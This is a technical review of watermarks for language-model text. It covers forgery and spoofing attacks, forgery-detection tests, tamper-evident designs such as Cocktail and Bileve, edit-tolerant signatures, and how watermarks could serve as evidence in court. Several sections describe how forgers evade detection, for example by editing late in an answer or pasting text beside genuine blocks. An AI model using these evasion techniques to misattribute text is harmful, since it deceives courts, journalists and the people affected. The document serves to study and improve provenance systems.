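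A public detector can make forgery even easier. Pang and colleagues showed that if a detector returns a numerical score, a forger can use the score to choose words that raise it. They proposed adding noise to the score and computing that noise from the text, so that a forger couldn't average it away with repeated queries. A detector that returns only yes or no, as OpenAI's does, gives a forger much less information.

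The success rates come from attacks on published schemes running on open models, not on the watermarks in Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. A company could make forgery harder by limiting access or using several keys. But Pang and colleagues found that using several keys creates another weakness, because someone who asks the same question under different keys can compare the answers and work out which words the model would have chosen without a watermark.

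### Traces that a forger leaves

Gloaguen and colleagues found that developers can measure a difference between learned forgeries and genuine output. A forger knows the color of a word in a given context only if that sequence appeared in the outputs he collected, and rare sequences may never appear. In forged text, a word is therefore more likely to be green when it is part of a common sequence. The developer's software has the key, so it can favor green words equally well in common and rare sequences.

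Even in genuine text, greenness depends somewhat on how common a sequence is, because very common sequences, such as "Principia Mathematica", are often forced choices that the watermark barely influences. To allow for this, the developer prompts its own model with the first 25 tokens of the suspect text and compares the continuation with the suspect text. If the strength of this dependence differs between the two, the test classifies the suspect text as forged.

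The test needs a lot of text. Gloaguen and colleagues set it to misclassify 1% of genuine watermarked texts as forged. For the stealing method against a three-token window, it caught 47% of forgeries at 500 tokens, 85% at 1,000 and all of them at 3,000. Against a two-token window, it caught 16% at 500 tokens and 91% at 3,000. At 200 tokens, the length of the drug answer, it caught only 3–25% in one set of experiments, depending on the window and the forgery method. When the researchers changed the watermarked model, it caught 45–59% at that length. A developer can pool several texts from the same source, which helps against someone who posts forgeries in bulk but not much against a single short fake.

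Forgers can't easily avoid detection by collecting more training data. On 1,000-token texts, at a stricter 0.1% error rate, the test caught 94% of forgeries, and it still caught 87% when forgers had nine times as much data. The researchers don't guarantee that the test will work on future methods, and they expect that a forger who learned the pattern adaptively might not leave the same traces.

A forgery test could also help an accuser when a developer tries to disown a real output by pointing to the published attacks and suggesting that somebody forged the watermark. The test would usually undermine that claim, because 99% of genuine texts pass. But running it requires the key, and the stronger form also requires the model, so the developer would be testing its own claim.

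The test does not help against piggyback spoofing. When Gloaguen and colleagues mixed up to 20% human writing into genuine outputs, or paraphrased them, the test still classified them as genuine. This is the right behavior, since otherwise ordinary editing would count as forgery. But it also means that the drug answer with "dangerous" in place of "safe" would pass both the watermark detector and the forgery test.

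### Watermarks that break when the meaning changes

An and colleagues tried to solve the piggyback problem by making the watermark depend on the text's meaning. Their system starts with an unmarked answer. A smaller mapping model converts the meaning of the whole answer into a green list, and the main model then paraphrases the answer while favoring words on that list. To check a text later, the detector runs the mapping model on it to produce a new green list, then measures the share of the text's words that are on the new list. If the meaning is unchanged, the new list should resemble the original and the share should be high. If someone has changed the meaning, the lists should differ and the share should fall.

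The researchers trained the mapping model on groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase that should give a similar list, and a distorted version that should give a different one. The distorted versions either contained hate speech or reversed the sentiment of the whole text or just its second half. Using the whole text also matters, because in an ordinary scheme a word's color depends only on what came before it, so changing "good" to "bad" at the end of a passage leaves all the earlier colors intact. A version of the new watermark that used only the preceding words did much worse when the edits came in the second half.

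The same group followed this with *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, which trains the mapping model directly on the detector's results. Training rewards the mapping model when the mark survives a paraphrase and disappears after a distortion. The table gives the ROC-AUC for news articles with Llama-3.1-8B. A good watermark has high figures in the first two columns and low ones in the last two.

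| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, one-token window | 100% | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| An and colleagues | 98% | 72% | 35% | 34% |
| *A Reinforcement Learning Framework* | 97% | 95% | 32% | 1% |

The improvement is large, and the second version, unlike the first, achieves it without making the mark less likely to survive paraphrase. Inserted hate speech almost always destroys the mark. The result for reversed sentiment is less clear. An ROC-AUC of 32% means that a reversed text outscores an unmarked one in about a third of random pairings. All the reversed texts might score slightly low, or a third might keep a high score while the rest score very low. In the second case, a forger could try several rewordings until one kept a high score.

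When the researchers trained the mapping model without a safeguard, it learned to recognize hate speech and paraphrase in general. It gave hateful text a low score whether or not the text had ever been watermarked, which earned the reward without protecting anything. They mostly fixed this by also training the model to give attacked but unwatermarked texts a neutral score.

A bigger gap is that both papers concentrate on sentiment and hate speech. An and colleagues built their mapping model from a sentiment classifier for tweets. Such a model may well detect a change from "safe" to "dangerous", but changing a dose from 50 mg to 500 mg doesn't alter the sentiment, and neither does subtracting five from Usain Bolt's count of gold medals. The follow-up paper acknowledges that it leaves translation, summarization and learned forgery untested, and that each new language model needs its own mapping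 model.

Learned forgery may be somewhat harder against these designs. A forger can guess the green list simply by assuming that the most frequent words in watermarked text are green. An and colleagues generated 5,000 watermarked texts to test this guess. It was right for 80–82% of those words under the ordinary green-list scheme and 53–66% under their own, where chance would give 50%.

Even when such a watermark works as intended, it gives the developer limited evidence, because a distorted text looks like one that never had a mark. *DualGuard* (2025), a rival design, criticizes An and colleagues on this point, because their method keeps malicious content from being credited to the developer but can't identify the content as malicious or trace its source. The same property can help a developer avoid responsibility. If a chatbot does give dangerous advice, someone can remove the mark by reversing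 the tone of the text, and the developer can then truthfully report finding no watermark. The reward in the follow-up paper also has no term for marking answers that were hateful from the start, the kind for which an accuser would most need the mark.

### Whose text is it after the edit?

One can object that piggyback spoofing isn't false attribution. The model wrote 199 of the 200 tokens in the edited drug answer, so a detector that credits the model is mostly right. Gloaguen and colleagues take this objection seriously. People routinely combine their own writing with a model's, and researchers broadly agree that watermarks should survive that. A rule that treats every edited text as spoofed would count most ordinary users as spoofers.

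The objection succeeds for some purposes. A teacher who wants to know whether a student relied on a chatbot doesn't care that the student changed a word. Anthropic's description of a positive result, that Claude was likely involved at some point, is true of the edited answer. If users of the detector concluded only that, the edit wouldn't harm the developer.

But the accuser is complaining about one sentence, and the 199 genuine tokens make the accusation look credible without making the developer responsible for that sentence. Added text also undermines the claim that the developer wrote most of what the detector flags. After 425 added tokens, the result is still positive, although the developer's share is 32%. A forger could leave the model's answer intact as a harmless opening and put everything objectionable in the added text.

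The developer's share of the text is the wrong measure of its responsibility. Suppose the model did write that the drug was safe to take with alcohol when it wasn't, and a patient corrected the spelling, cut two paragraphs and added her own notes before showing the document to a lawyer. The model might now have written less than half of it, but the developer would still be responsible for the sentence that led to her injury. In the forged version, the model wrote almost everything except the sentence that matters. The detector can flag both documents, but if the developer replied "most of this is ours, but we didn't write that," the denial would be true only of the forged one.

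## A text watermark with one robust and one fragile signal

A developer that wants to say a text is mostly its own but has been changed needs a detector that can distinguish altered text from unaltered text. Pang and colleagues had suggested pairing a robust watermark with a fragile one, and in August 2026 Feng and colleagues published such a design, called Cocktail. It puts two hidden signals into every token. One survives editing and indicates whether the text came from the model, while the other breaks at the first edit and indicates whether the text has changed since. The detector scores both signals and returns one of three verdicts: Intact, Tampered or No-Watermark.

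### Two signals in every token

Each signal has its own secret key and its own green words, and the two differ in how much of the preceding text determines which words are green. The robust signal uses one preceding token, as in the drug example, so a few edits barely weaken it. The fragile signal uses everything the model has written so far, so changing one word changes the input for every later token and makes the colors random from there on. It needs this long window to detect tampering reliably. When Feng and colleagues cut the window to 200 characters, the detector caught 88% of tampered texts, and at 40 characters it caught 7%.

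Such a sensitive signal can also break when nobody has edited the text. The detector has to split the text back into tokens, and these sometimes differ from the tokens the model generated. *Look It Up* (2026) cites measurements on Llama 2 7B in which this changed fewer than 0.3% of tokens but affected at least one token in 33.6% of 200-token texts. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), a mismatch in an ordinary watermark affects only the scores of that token and of tokens whose windows include it. If a signal depends on the whole preceding text, however, one early mismatch would ruin the signal for every later token.

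Cocktail therefore calculates its colors from the characters of the text instead of the token numbers. It first normalizes those characters by removing invisible characters and extra spaces, converting everything to lower case, replacing lookalike letters (such as the Cyrillic "а") with Latin ones and standardizing typographic variants. Feng and colleagues tested this by swapping 30% of the eligible letters for lookalikes. Without normalization, the detector attributed only a third of the texts to the model and flagged all of those as tampered. With normalization, it attributed all the texts to the model and flagged 1% as tampered.

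Normalization also determines which changes count as edits. Lower-casing makes "5 mW" and "5 MW" identical, although the second is a billion times the first, and the typographic step turns 10² into 102. Text with either change would probably still get the verdict Intact.

Cocktail fits both signals into one token using the tournament sampling behind SynthID-Text, with 30 rounds. In the 1:1 version, the rounds alternate between the two signals. In the 4:1 version, every fifth round is for the fragile signal and the rest are for the robust one. As in SynthID-Text, the rounds leave the model's average word probabilities unchanged. But each round leaves less randomness in the model's choice for later rounds to use, so strengthening one signal weakens the other.

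A simpler design would assign each token to only one signal. Feng and colleagues tried this and found that the detector scores a lot of noise because it can't determine which token carries which signal. The robust score of unedited text fell from 9.4 to 6.1, and the detector needed about twice as much text to compensate.

### The two-threshold rule

The detector calculates a score for each signal, $z_r$ for the robust one and $z_f$ for the fragile one, and compares them with thresholds $\tau_r$ and $\tau_f$:

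$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{Intact} & \text{if } z_r > \tau_r \text{ and } z_f > \tau_f \\ \text{Tampered} & \text{if } z_r > \tau_r \text{ and } z_f \le \tau_f \\ \text{No-Watermark} & \text{if } z_r \le \tau_r \end{cases}$$

A low fragile score is evidence of tampering only when the robust score has already linked the text to the model, because text that never had a watermark also has a fragile score near zero. Feng and colleagues set the robust threshold $\tau_r$ so that 1% of unmarked texts exceed it, and the fragile threshold $\tau_f$ so that 1% of unedited watermarked texts fall below it.

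In one example, Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, wrote a cheerful passage about tiki bars in Miami. Changing nine of its 200 words made it gloomy, with the writer's best swimsuit becoming the worst and a tiki bar renaissance becoming a decline. The robust score fell only from 11.29 to 10.63, but the fragile score fell from 9.63 to −0.78, so the verdict was Tampered.

### Edits near the end

The fragile signal is much better at catching early edits than late ones. Suppose 75% of the tokens in a 200-token answer are green under the fragile signal, for a score of 7.1. If someone changes token 20, the 19 tokens before it keep their colors, but the other 181 each now have a 50% chance of being green. About 105 tokens should then be green, for a score of 0.7, which makes the tampering obvious. If someone changes token 190, only the last 11 tokens are affected. About 147 should be green, for a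 score of 6.7, which is hard to distinguish from the score of an untouched text.

Under the same assumptions, one untouched text in a hundred would have fewer than about 136 green tokens, so the threshold would be about 5.1. A single edit at about token 144 would have an even chance of being detected, and edits in the last quarter of the answer would usually pass as Intact. A false 20-token sentence added at the end would also usually pass, because the score would still be 6.7.

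This arithmetic is simplified. Cocktail scores each token in several fragile rounds rather than one, and the signal's strength varies from word to word, so the real boundary may be elsewhere. But changing the last word can affect only that word's score, however many rounds there are.

Feng and colleagues did not test late edits. They acknowledge that such edits damage only the tail of the fragile signal, and they leave a possible remedy, scoring the end of a text separately, to future work. In their tampering tests, they replaced 5% or 10% of tokens at random, or had another model reverse a text's sentiment by changing 5–30% of the words. These changes are easier to detect than a single late edit, such as changing "safe" to "dangerous" in the closing sentence. With 15 random replacements in 300 tokens, the earliest usually comes around token 19, so nearly all of the fragile signal is lost.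 The detectors also scored at most the first 300 tokens of texts that could run to 512, so any edit after token 300 could not have changed the verdict.

### What the experiments found

The researchers used Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B with two sets of prompts, one of news article openings and one of questions that call for long answers. For each model and prompt set, they generated 500 texts with each watermark. They compared Cocktail with the green-list scheme, Unigram, SynthID-Text and SIR, which derives its lists from the meaning of the preceding text. At a 1% false-positive rate, Cocktail caught between 89.5% and 100% of tampered texts, while none of the others caught more than 23.1%.

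That margin overstates Cocktail's advantage. Each competitor has a single signal designed to survive edits, and the test used that signal to detect edits. The comparison also left out the watermark from An and colleagues, which should break when the meaning changes. Cocktail's lowest detection rate is therefore more informative than its lead. The figures below are for Llama-3.2-1B on news articles and are percentages, except for perplexity.

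| Watermark | Attributed after paraphrase | Attributed after translation to French and back | Tampering caught, sentiment reversed | Tampering caught, random replacements | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 86.0 | 76.4 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| Unigram | 98.2 | 78.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| SynthID-Text | 91.2 | 93.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| SIR | 87.4 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Cocktail 1:1 | 82.0 | 93.2 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 9.3 |
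| Cocktail 4:1 | 92.4 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, and lower is usually better. Cocktail's perplexity ranged from 7.5 to 9.3 across all settings, compared with 7.1 to 10.6 for the competitors, so the second signal did not visibly reduce quality by this measure.

The design has a small effect on attribution. Cocktail recognized at least 99.7% of unedited texts. After paraphrase or translation, the 4:1 version beat every competitor in only one of eight comparisons and trailed the best competitor by 1 to 7 points in the others. Against SynthID-Text alone, its results ranged from about 5 points worse to 5 points better.

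### Bileve, the signature-based predecessor

*Bileve* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines a robust signal with a fragile one, a digital signature. The model writes 44 tokens, and the developer's software signs them and converts the signature into a string of bits. Each later token carries one bit of this string. A hash function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the highest-ranked candidate that matches the next bit. The ranking follows a preset random sequence, which supplies the robust signal. If the signature fails but the text still follows the sequence, the detector classifies the text as model output that was later changed. After random edits to 10% of the tokens, a signature alone identified none of the model's texts, while Bileve identified at least 99.8%.

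Bileve distinguishes five cases, because text that the model's owner finds suspicious may still carry a valid signature. When it does, a further test checks each segment against the random sequence. A segment that matches badly suggests that somebody replaced words without breaking the signature. If every segment matches, the model probably wrote the offensive text itself, and its safeguards need improvement.

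Feng and colleagues ran the published Bileve code on Llama-3.2-1B and found that the signature failed on 91.1% of unedited texts. Every signature passed when they checked the original token IDs instead of the delivered text, so the failures came from splitting the text back into tokens. This is plausible because, at the error rate measured for Llama 2, about two thirds of Bileve's 556-token texts would contain at least one mismatched token, which is enough to make the signature fail.

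The signature also protects only the 44 tokens it signs. In the rest of the text, about half the vocabulary has the right bit at any position, so replacing "safe" with "dangerous" has about an even chance of leaving the signature valid. The odds are better if the forger would also accept "harmful" or "risky". Zhou and colleagues foresaw this attack but considered it difficult because the new word must also fit the context. Their defense is the segment test, which runs only if the model's owner raises a doubt.

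Bileve also damages the writing, because the software has to choose another word when the only sensible one has the wrong bit. Feng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 62.2, compared with 10.3 for Cocktail. Zhou and colleagues reported that human evaluators noticed no loss of quality, but one of their sample outputs contains the sentence "You are well manner, versing normal silence". Checking a text took 144 seconds. With default settings, the lowest false-positive probability the robust test can give is 1 in 21, so it can't reach the 1% level that Feng and colleagues used.

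One advantage of Bileve for an accuser is that outsiders can run the check. Zhou and colleagues designed it that way because a developer that keeps its detector private could manipulate the results. Cocktail's detector, by contrast, needs both secret keys.

### What "Tampered" tells a journalist or a court

A verdict of Tampered means the text carries the developer's robust signal but lacks the fragile one. It doesn't show what changed, who changed it or how serious the change was. Either a corrected spelling in the first line or a reversed safety warning in the second pushes the fragile score to near zero. The detector doesn't have the original text, so it can't compare the two versions.

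The verdict can also be Tampered when none of the AI's words have been altered. A patient who copies only the second half of a chatbot's answer changes the text that the fragile signal depends on, as does a journalist who pastes an answer below a sentence of introduction. If the passage is long enough for the robust signal to register, both will get Tampered, and the developer could truthfully tell a court that the text failed its integrity check.

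A text with a Tampered verdict may even contain nothing the model wrote. Feng and colleagues argue that learned forgeries will probably get this verdict, because a forger can learn a signal with a one-token window far more easily than one that depends on all the preceding text. They did not test this. If they are right, the verdict protects the developer, but its name is misleading, since there was no original to tamper with.

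Other designs try to show where an edit is. Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*, made the model alternate between word lists in a fixed order, so that a break in the pattern would show where the text was edited. Deng, Siddeek and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-ECC*, divided the text into blocks of seven tokens, each followed by a boundary word. The colors in a block had to form one of ten permitted patterns out of 128, and an edit usually broke the pattern. At the strongest setting on the model Qwen3-8B, the detector flagged 93% of blocks with harmless edits, such as grammar fixes, and 90% of blocks with malicious ones, so it could locate edits but not distinguish the two kinds. Perplexity at that setting was 67, compared with about 2 for unwatermarked text. A mild setting lowered it to 23, but the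 detector then flagged only 26% of randomly edited blocks.

*DualGuard* uses one watermark while the text is harmless and switches to another when the text turns malicious. A malicious passage with the second watermark probably came from the model, and one without it was probably added later. On news text from a small model, the method detected 82% of spoofed texts at a 10% false-positive rate, but only 35% at 5%.

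Cocktail's verdict is also statistical, and its 1% error rates apply only to text like that used to set the thresholds. Suppose a developer sets them on 200-token answers, at 2.3 for the robust signal and 5.1 for the fragile one. An untouched 50-token answer with 75% green tokens scores about 3.5 on both, so Cocktail labels it Tampered. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated a related mismatch in a one-signal detector. They calibrated it on unedited text to reject 10% of watermarked documents, but it rejected at least 80% when 15% of the tokens were replaced. They recommend an "inconclusive" verdict for scores that fit both possibilities, but Cocktail doesn't have one.

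An American court would probably ask about these error rates, because a method's known error rate is one of five factors that federal judges weigh under the *Daubert* standard when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) judged that none of three ordinary watermarks met more than two of the five factors. The detectors missed 70–83% of the 30 unedited texts tested for each method. Feng and colleagues got nearly perfect detection from the same three methods, with different models and settings. An expert witness would therefore need error rates for the developer's own system, measured on text of the same length and kind as the text in dispute.

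Only someone with the keys can measure those rates or repeat the test. A developer that raised the fragile threshold after seeing a patient's text could change the verdict from Intact to Tampered without altering the text. Delbianco and colleagues would prohibit any change to the scoring once a disputed document arrives, but the patient could confirm compliance only if the developer had made a prior commitment of the kind *VOW* proposes.

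## A watermark built on signatures that tolerate edits

If a published key fixed how much editing was allowed and anyone could run the check, a developer couldn't change a verdict after seeing a patient's text. Ordinary signatures already work this way, but they allow no edits. In February 2026, Lin and colleagues described a text watermark built on signatures that allow some. Their paper contains definitions, a construction and proofs, but no experiments. The definitions are useful even if nobody builds the scheme, because they set out what a watermark must guarantee before it can show that a particular model wrote a text.

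### Why soundness doesn't stop framing

The paper defines a watermarking scheme as three programs. One creates a secret key for watermarking and another key for verifying. The watermarking program takes a prompt and the secret key and produces an answer. The verifier takes the verification key and any text, and returns yes or no. In a public-key scheme, the developer publishes the verification key. In a secret-key scheme, the developer keeps it private and at most lets others submit texts for checking.

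Such a scheme can offer five guarantees:

- Correctness: an answer that nobody has edited verifies.
- Soundness: a text that somebody wrote independently of the keys doesn't verify.
- Robustness: nobody can edit an answer mildly and make verification fail.
- Unforgeability: nobody can produce a text that verifies but is far from every answer the model gave them.
- Undetectability: without the keys, nobody can distinguish the watermarked model from the unmarked one, however many prompts they try. This is stricter than being distortion-free, since some distortion-free schemes leave each answer's probabilities unchanged but show a pattern across many answers.

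The last three hold against attackers with realistic computing power, except with a probability that becomes negligible as the keys get longer. Texts that violate them may exist, but nobody can find one in a feasible time.

Soundness doesn't cover a forger who has queried the model, because its answers depend on the key. Robustness has to hold even against an attacker who has collected many answers and tested texts against the detector.

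Soundness also doesn't protect an honest writer who reads a chatbot's answer and then thoroughly rewrites it in her own words. Under an unforgeable scheme, her text won't verify if it is far enough from the answer. Lin and colleagues add that people may pick up models' phrasing as generated text spreads, so even writing that isn't based on any particular answer may not be fully independent of the key.

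### Closeness rules

Unforgeability depends on what "far" means, and the definitions leave that open. They contain a closeness rule, written Φ, which can be any test that a computer can run efficiently on two texts, returning 1 if they are close and 0 if they aren't. A watermark is robust and unforgeable under Φ if the following holds, except with negligible probability, for any text ζ that an attacker comes up with:

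$$\text{Ver}(\zeta) = 1 \iff \Phi(\zeta, y) = 1 \text{ for some answer } y \text{ that the attacker saw}$$

This condition makes the watermark robust, because texts close to a real answer verify, and unforgeable, because only those texts do. Verification doesn't depend on who made the copy, so if a rival's model has memorized an answer and repeats it, the copy verifies. The paper suggests using this as evidence that the rival trained on the developer's outputs.

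The strictest rule counts two texts as close only if they are identical, so a text verifies only if the model wrote exactly that text, which is what an ordinary signature guarantees. Any looser rule makes the signal edit-tolerant. The rule the paper works out in full uses Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ, and allows the strings to differ in up to a fixed fraction of positions.

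With a tolerance of 10%, 100 bits of a 1,000-bit passage may change. Numbering the tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits each, so the passage is about 59 tokens long. A forger who changes 50 bits to make the passage harmful can replace any two tokens, and five or six on average, because two unrelated numbers agree on about half their bits. Replacing "safe" with "dangerous" changes at most 17 bits.

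The edited passage is close to the original under the rule, so robustness requires it to verify. It doesn't count as a forgery, because unforgeability only excludes texts that are far from the original. Better engineering can't change this, because a verifier that rejected the passage would not meet the definition of robustness.

Lowering the tolerance to 1% would allow only 10 bits to change, but about five in six single-token replacements would still pass. Whether the replacement involving "dangerous" was among them would depend on the numbers the two words happened to have in the vocabulary.

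The framework accepts any efficient rule, so in principle a rule could count a text as far from the original if its meaning has been reversed. Someone would have to write that rule as a program that forgers can't fool, and then find the framework's other components for it. Lin and colleagues think signatures based on edit distance, which also counts insertions and deletions, are within reach. These would help a patient whose copy is missing a few words, but reversing the meaning by changing one word is a small edit by that measure too.

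### Signing a hash that preserves closeness

The new scheme signs a property-preserving hash instead of the cryptographic hash that an ordinary signature covers. Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan introduced property-preserving hashes in 2019. A program can use the hashes of two texts to calculate whether the texts are close under Φ. The answer has to be right even when someone who knows the hash function chooses the texts to cause an error, a guarantee that embeddings don't offer.

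To sign a passage $y$, the developer's software does two things:

1. It calculates the property-preserving hash $h(y)$.
2. It signs $h(y)$ with an ordinary signature scheme, which gives a value $\tau$. The pair $(h(y), \tau)$ is the robust signature.

To check a passage ζ against that pair, the verifier tests whether $\tau$ is a valid signature of $h(y)$, computes $h(\zeta)$, and uses the two hashes to decide whether ζ is close to $y$.

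The proof that forging such a signature is infeasible has two cases. Suppose a forger gets a passage accepted that is far from every text the developer signed. If the developer never issued the pair the forger used, the forger has forged an ordinary signature. If the developer did issue it, the forger has found two distant texts that the hash treats as close. Both are assumed to be infeasible, so the forgery is too.

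Tolerating edits makes the signature longer. A standard cryptographic hash can stay at 256 bits however long the text is, but a hash that tolerates edits must grow with the text. Lin and colleagues prove that tolerating $r$ changed bits out of $n$ takes at least $\log_2 \binom{n}{r}$ bits. For 100 changes in 1,000 bits, the minimum is about 464 bits, not counting the ordinary signature.

### Hiding the signature in the words

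A signature in a separate file gets lost when somebody copies the text, so researchers have tried to hide the signature in the text itself. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) wanted a check that anyone could run, partly because a company accused in court of generating a text shouldn't be the one to test it.

In this scheme the model writes a short opening segment, and the software hashes and signs it. The model then writes the next 16 or 32 characters, and the software hashes those. If the hash gives the next bit of the signature, the software keeps the segment. Otherwise it discards the segment and has the model try again, so each bit takes two attempts on average. Where the model has no real choice of words, the software can leave a wrong bit for an error-correcting code to repair.

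In tests on open models, GPT-4 Turbo's quality ratings showed no clear difference between marked and unmarked text, and a check took about a hundredth of a second. But one signature, 328 or 360 bits with its error correction, filled about 1,000 tokens with the shorter segments and 2,000 with the longer ones, so it was too long for the 200-token drug answer. The guarantee of surviving edits is also weak, because it requires an unbroken run of text twice as long as one complete signed unit.

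The signature covers only the opening segment. Anyone with the public key can work out the signature bits from a genuine answer, keep its opening, and have another model write new text whose hashes give the same bits. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that a text that verifies and some genuine answer share a stretch as long as the signed segment. Bileve left most of its text unprotected in a similar way. A developer can sign a longer opening, but the text must then be longer too.

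*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes a more robust way to hide the signature. Its codes turn a message into a string that looks random to anyone without the key, and the model's choices follow that string as closely as the text allows. The decoder can recover the message even if many bits are wrong. But the message is still an ordinary signature, so it no longer verifies if the signed words are edited.

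Lin and colleagues replace the ordinary signature with a robust one. The model writes in blocks of fixed length, and each block after the first carries a robust signature of the block before it. The verifier slides a window two blocks long across a text. At each position, it decodes a signature from the second half of the window and checks it against the first half. The verifier accepts the text if the check succeeds at any position.

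A text verifies as a whole even if only part of it came from the model. The designers wanted this so that the scheme would catch an essay with two copied pages. But someone can also paste a libelous paragraph next to two genuine blocks, and the combined document will verify.

There is also a gap at the end of the chain. When the detector accepts a window, the first block is guaranteed to be close to something the model wrote, but the second block is guaranteed only to carry the signature. In the public-key version, the same key hides and reads messages, so anyone can use it to hide one. A forger can therefore keep one genuine block and have another model write a new second block that carries the same signature, which makes half of the accepted window his own text.

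The verifier can require a longer chain. If it requires ten consecutive blocks, a positive result covers nine of them, but an honest user must then supply ten consecutive blocks with few edits. The paper suggests that better ways of hiding messages could narrow the gap.

Insertions cause a different problem because Hamming distance compares position by position. One added word shifts the rest of its block and can misalign most of it. The sliding window finds the later blocks again, so the watermark can still be detected in a long document, but may not be in an answer of only two blocks.

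### Recovering the original passage

The same hash that tolerates edits can also be used to undo them. Lin and colleagues call a watermark recoverable if the original passages can be reconstructed from an edited text. They prove that every property-preserving hash for Hamming distance makes this possible if it tolerates changes to fewer than half the bits, and their proof includes a procedure for doing it.

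Suppose that a 1,000-bit block has 50 changed bits and that the tolerance is 100. The verifier has the edited block and the original's hash, and with these it can test whether any candidate block is within 100 bits of the original. Recovery then takes three steps:

1. Starting from the edited block, flip one bit after another and leave each one flipped, until the test first fails. The candidate just before that point differs from the original in exactly 100 places.
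2. From that candidate, flip each bit on its own and then restore it. If the test passes, the flip removed a difference, so that bit was wrong. If the test fails, the flip added a difference, so that bit was right.
3. Correct the 100 wrong bits.

This takes about 2,000 tests and gives back the original block exactly. It doesn't need the model, the prompt or the developer's logs.

For the drug answer, a yes would be misleading, but the recovered passage would have "safe" where the post has "dangerous", so anyone could see the change. The pharmacist who rewrote an answer for a leaflet could learn whether the mistake was there before she rewrote it. If the model wrote "safe" and the developer accused the patient of changing the word, recovery would return "safe". A second guarantee, unforgeable recoverability, means a forger can't make the procedure return words the model never gave him.

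Recovery also makes the choice of closeness rule less important, because a person who has the original can judge the edit directly. A court cares whether the disputed sentence is in the recovered text, and it can learn little about that from the number of changed bits. Recovery would also help with the pasted paragraph, since text added beside the genuine blocks would be missing from the recovered text.

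Recovery always loses the last block of a chain, so a false claim in the closing lines of an answer could go unexamined. Heavy rewriting exceeds the edits the watermark can tolerate. The watermark can also compromise privacy. If a patient replaces her name with a row of X's before posting an answer, and the change is within the tolerance, anyone with the public verification key could recover her name.

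### An answer under the wrong question

Even a perfectly recovered answer can mislead if someone changes the question. In *Let Watermarks Speak*, Bai (2025) describes one user asking ChatGPT how to cook a steak and another asking what to do about a pet that has died. An attacker presents the steak advice, to sear it in a hot pan and finish it in the oven, as the reply about the pet. The answer's wording is unchanged, so a watermark or signature on it would verify. The definition in the Lin paper has the same weakness because its closeness rule compares only answers, not prompts.

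Bai's remedy hashes the prompt and hides the hash, bit by bit, in the answer. The software then hashes each new stretch of text and hides that hash in the stretch that follows. To hide a bit, it chooses between two arrangements of the model's probabilities, neither of which changes any word's chance of appearing. The detector can read the hidden bits after moderate editing and compares them with a fresh hash of the text. A mismatch shows roughly where an edit happened. If somebody supplies the wrong prompt, its hash won't match either.

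Bai claims its watermark is both robust and unforgeable, but it uses "unforgeable" differently from the Lin paper. Edited text still registers as watermarked, and a hash mismatch warns that someone changed it. This is close to Cocktail's verdict of Tampered, but it also shows where the change is. The hashes can't show the original wording, and any edit triggers the warning. Detection requires the secret key, so a patient would again depend on the developer to run it.

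### Which parts are theorems

The general result is a theorem. If a closeness rule has a robust signature scheme and a way of hiding messages that survives the same edits, the two combine into a watermark that is undetectable, robust and unforgeable. It is recoverable as well if the signatures are. Lin and colleagues supply both components only for substitutions, in two versions:

| | Secret-key version | Public-key version |
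|---|---|---|
| Who can run the check | The developer | Anyone |
| Substitutions tolerated | A constant fraction of each block, below a quarter | A fraction that shrinks toward zero as blocks get longer; the start of each block must be intact |
| Main assumptions | Standard hashes and signatures are secure; a problem about solving noisy linear equations is very hard | Standard hashes and signatures are secure; some hash functions behave like truly random ones |
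| Text required | Very unpredictable throughout | Some unpredictability in every short segment |

The 10% tolerance in the earlier example is therefore available only in the version the developer controls. A patient who wants to run the check without the developer has to accept a much smaller tolerance.

The secret-key version also needs text that is far less predictable than ordinary prose. Its codes can correct errors in fewer than a quarter of the bits, and generating the text introduces some errors before anyone edits it. When the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the software can always make the bit match the code, but when one value has probability 1, the bit matches only half the time, by chance. Keeping mismatches below a quarter therefore requires more than half a bit of entropy per bit of text. At 17 bits per token, that is equivalent to choosing each token from about 360 equally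 likely ones.

The paper's stated condition is stricter still, and no text can meet it. It requires a block of $n$ bits to contain at least $4\sqrt{1/2 - \epsilon}\,n$ bits of unpredictability, with $\epsilon$ below 1/4. That is more than $2n$, but the block can contain at most $n$. The formula has the same form as one in Christ and Gunn's work, where it makes sense because their codes tolerate errors in almost half the bits. A tighter calculation would probably repair the result. The general theorem isn't affected, since it takes the hiding method as given.

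Space is another obstacle. At a 10% tolerance, the hash alone is about 47% as long as its block, and the next block has to carry it. The signature that Fairoze and colleagues hid in about 1,000 tokens was roughly 2% of the text's length, counting each token as 17 bits. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December make a switch to post-quantum signatures more urgent, but those signatures are longer. A signature under ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, is at least 2,420 bytes long and would need more than 50,000 tokens at the density that Fairoze's group achieved.

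Some designers have given up the cryptographic guarantee to avoid these costs. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* describes a 2026 proposal by Bashir in which the model favors a public and a private set of green words to different degrees.

### Whether the same approach works for images

An image has far more room for a hidden signature than a paragraph does, but it is harder to define when two images are close. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) starts with an exact scheme that signs all but the lowest bit of each color value and hides the signature invisibly in those lowest bits. Forging the watermark would require breaking the signature or the hash, but the scheme is not designed to survive ordinary processing.

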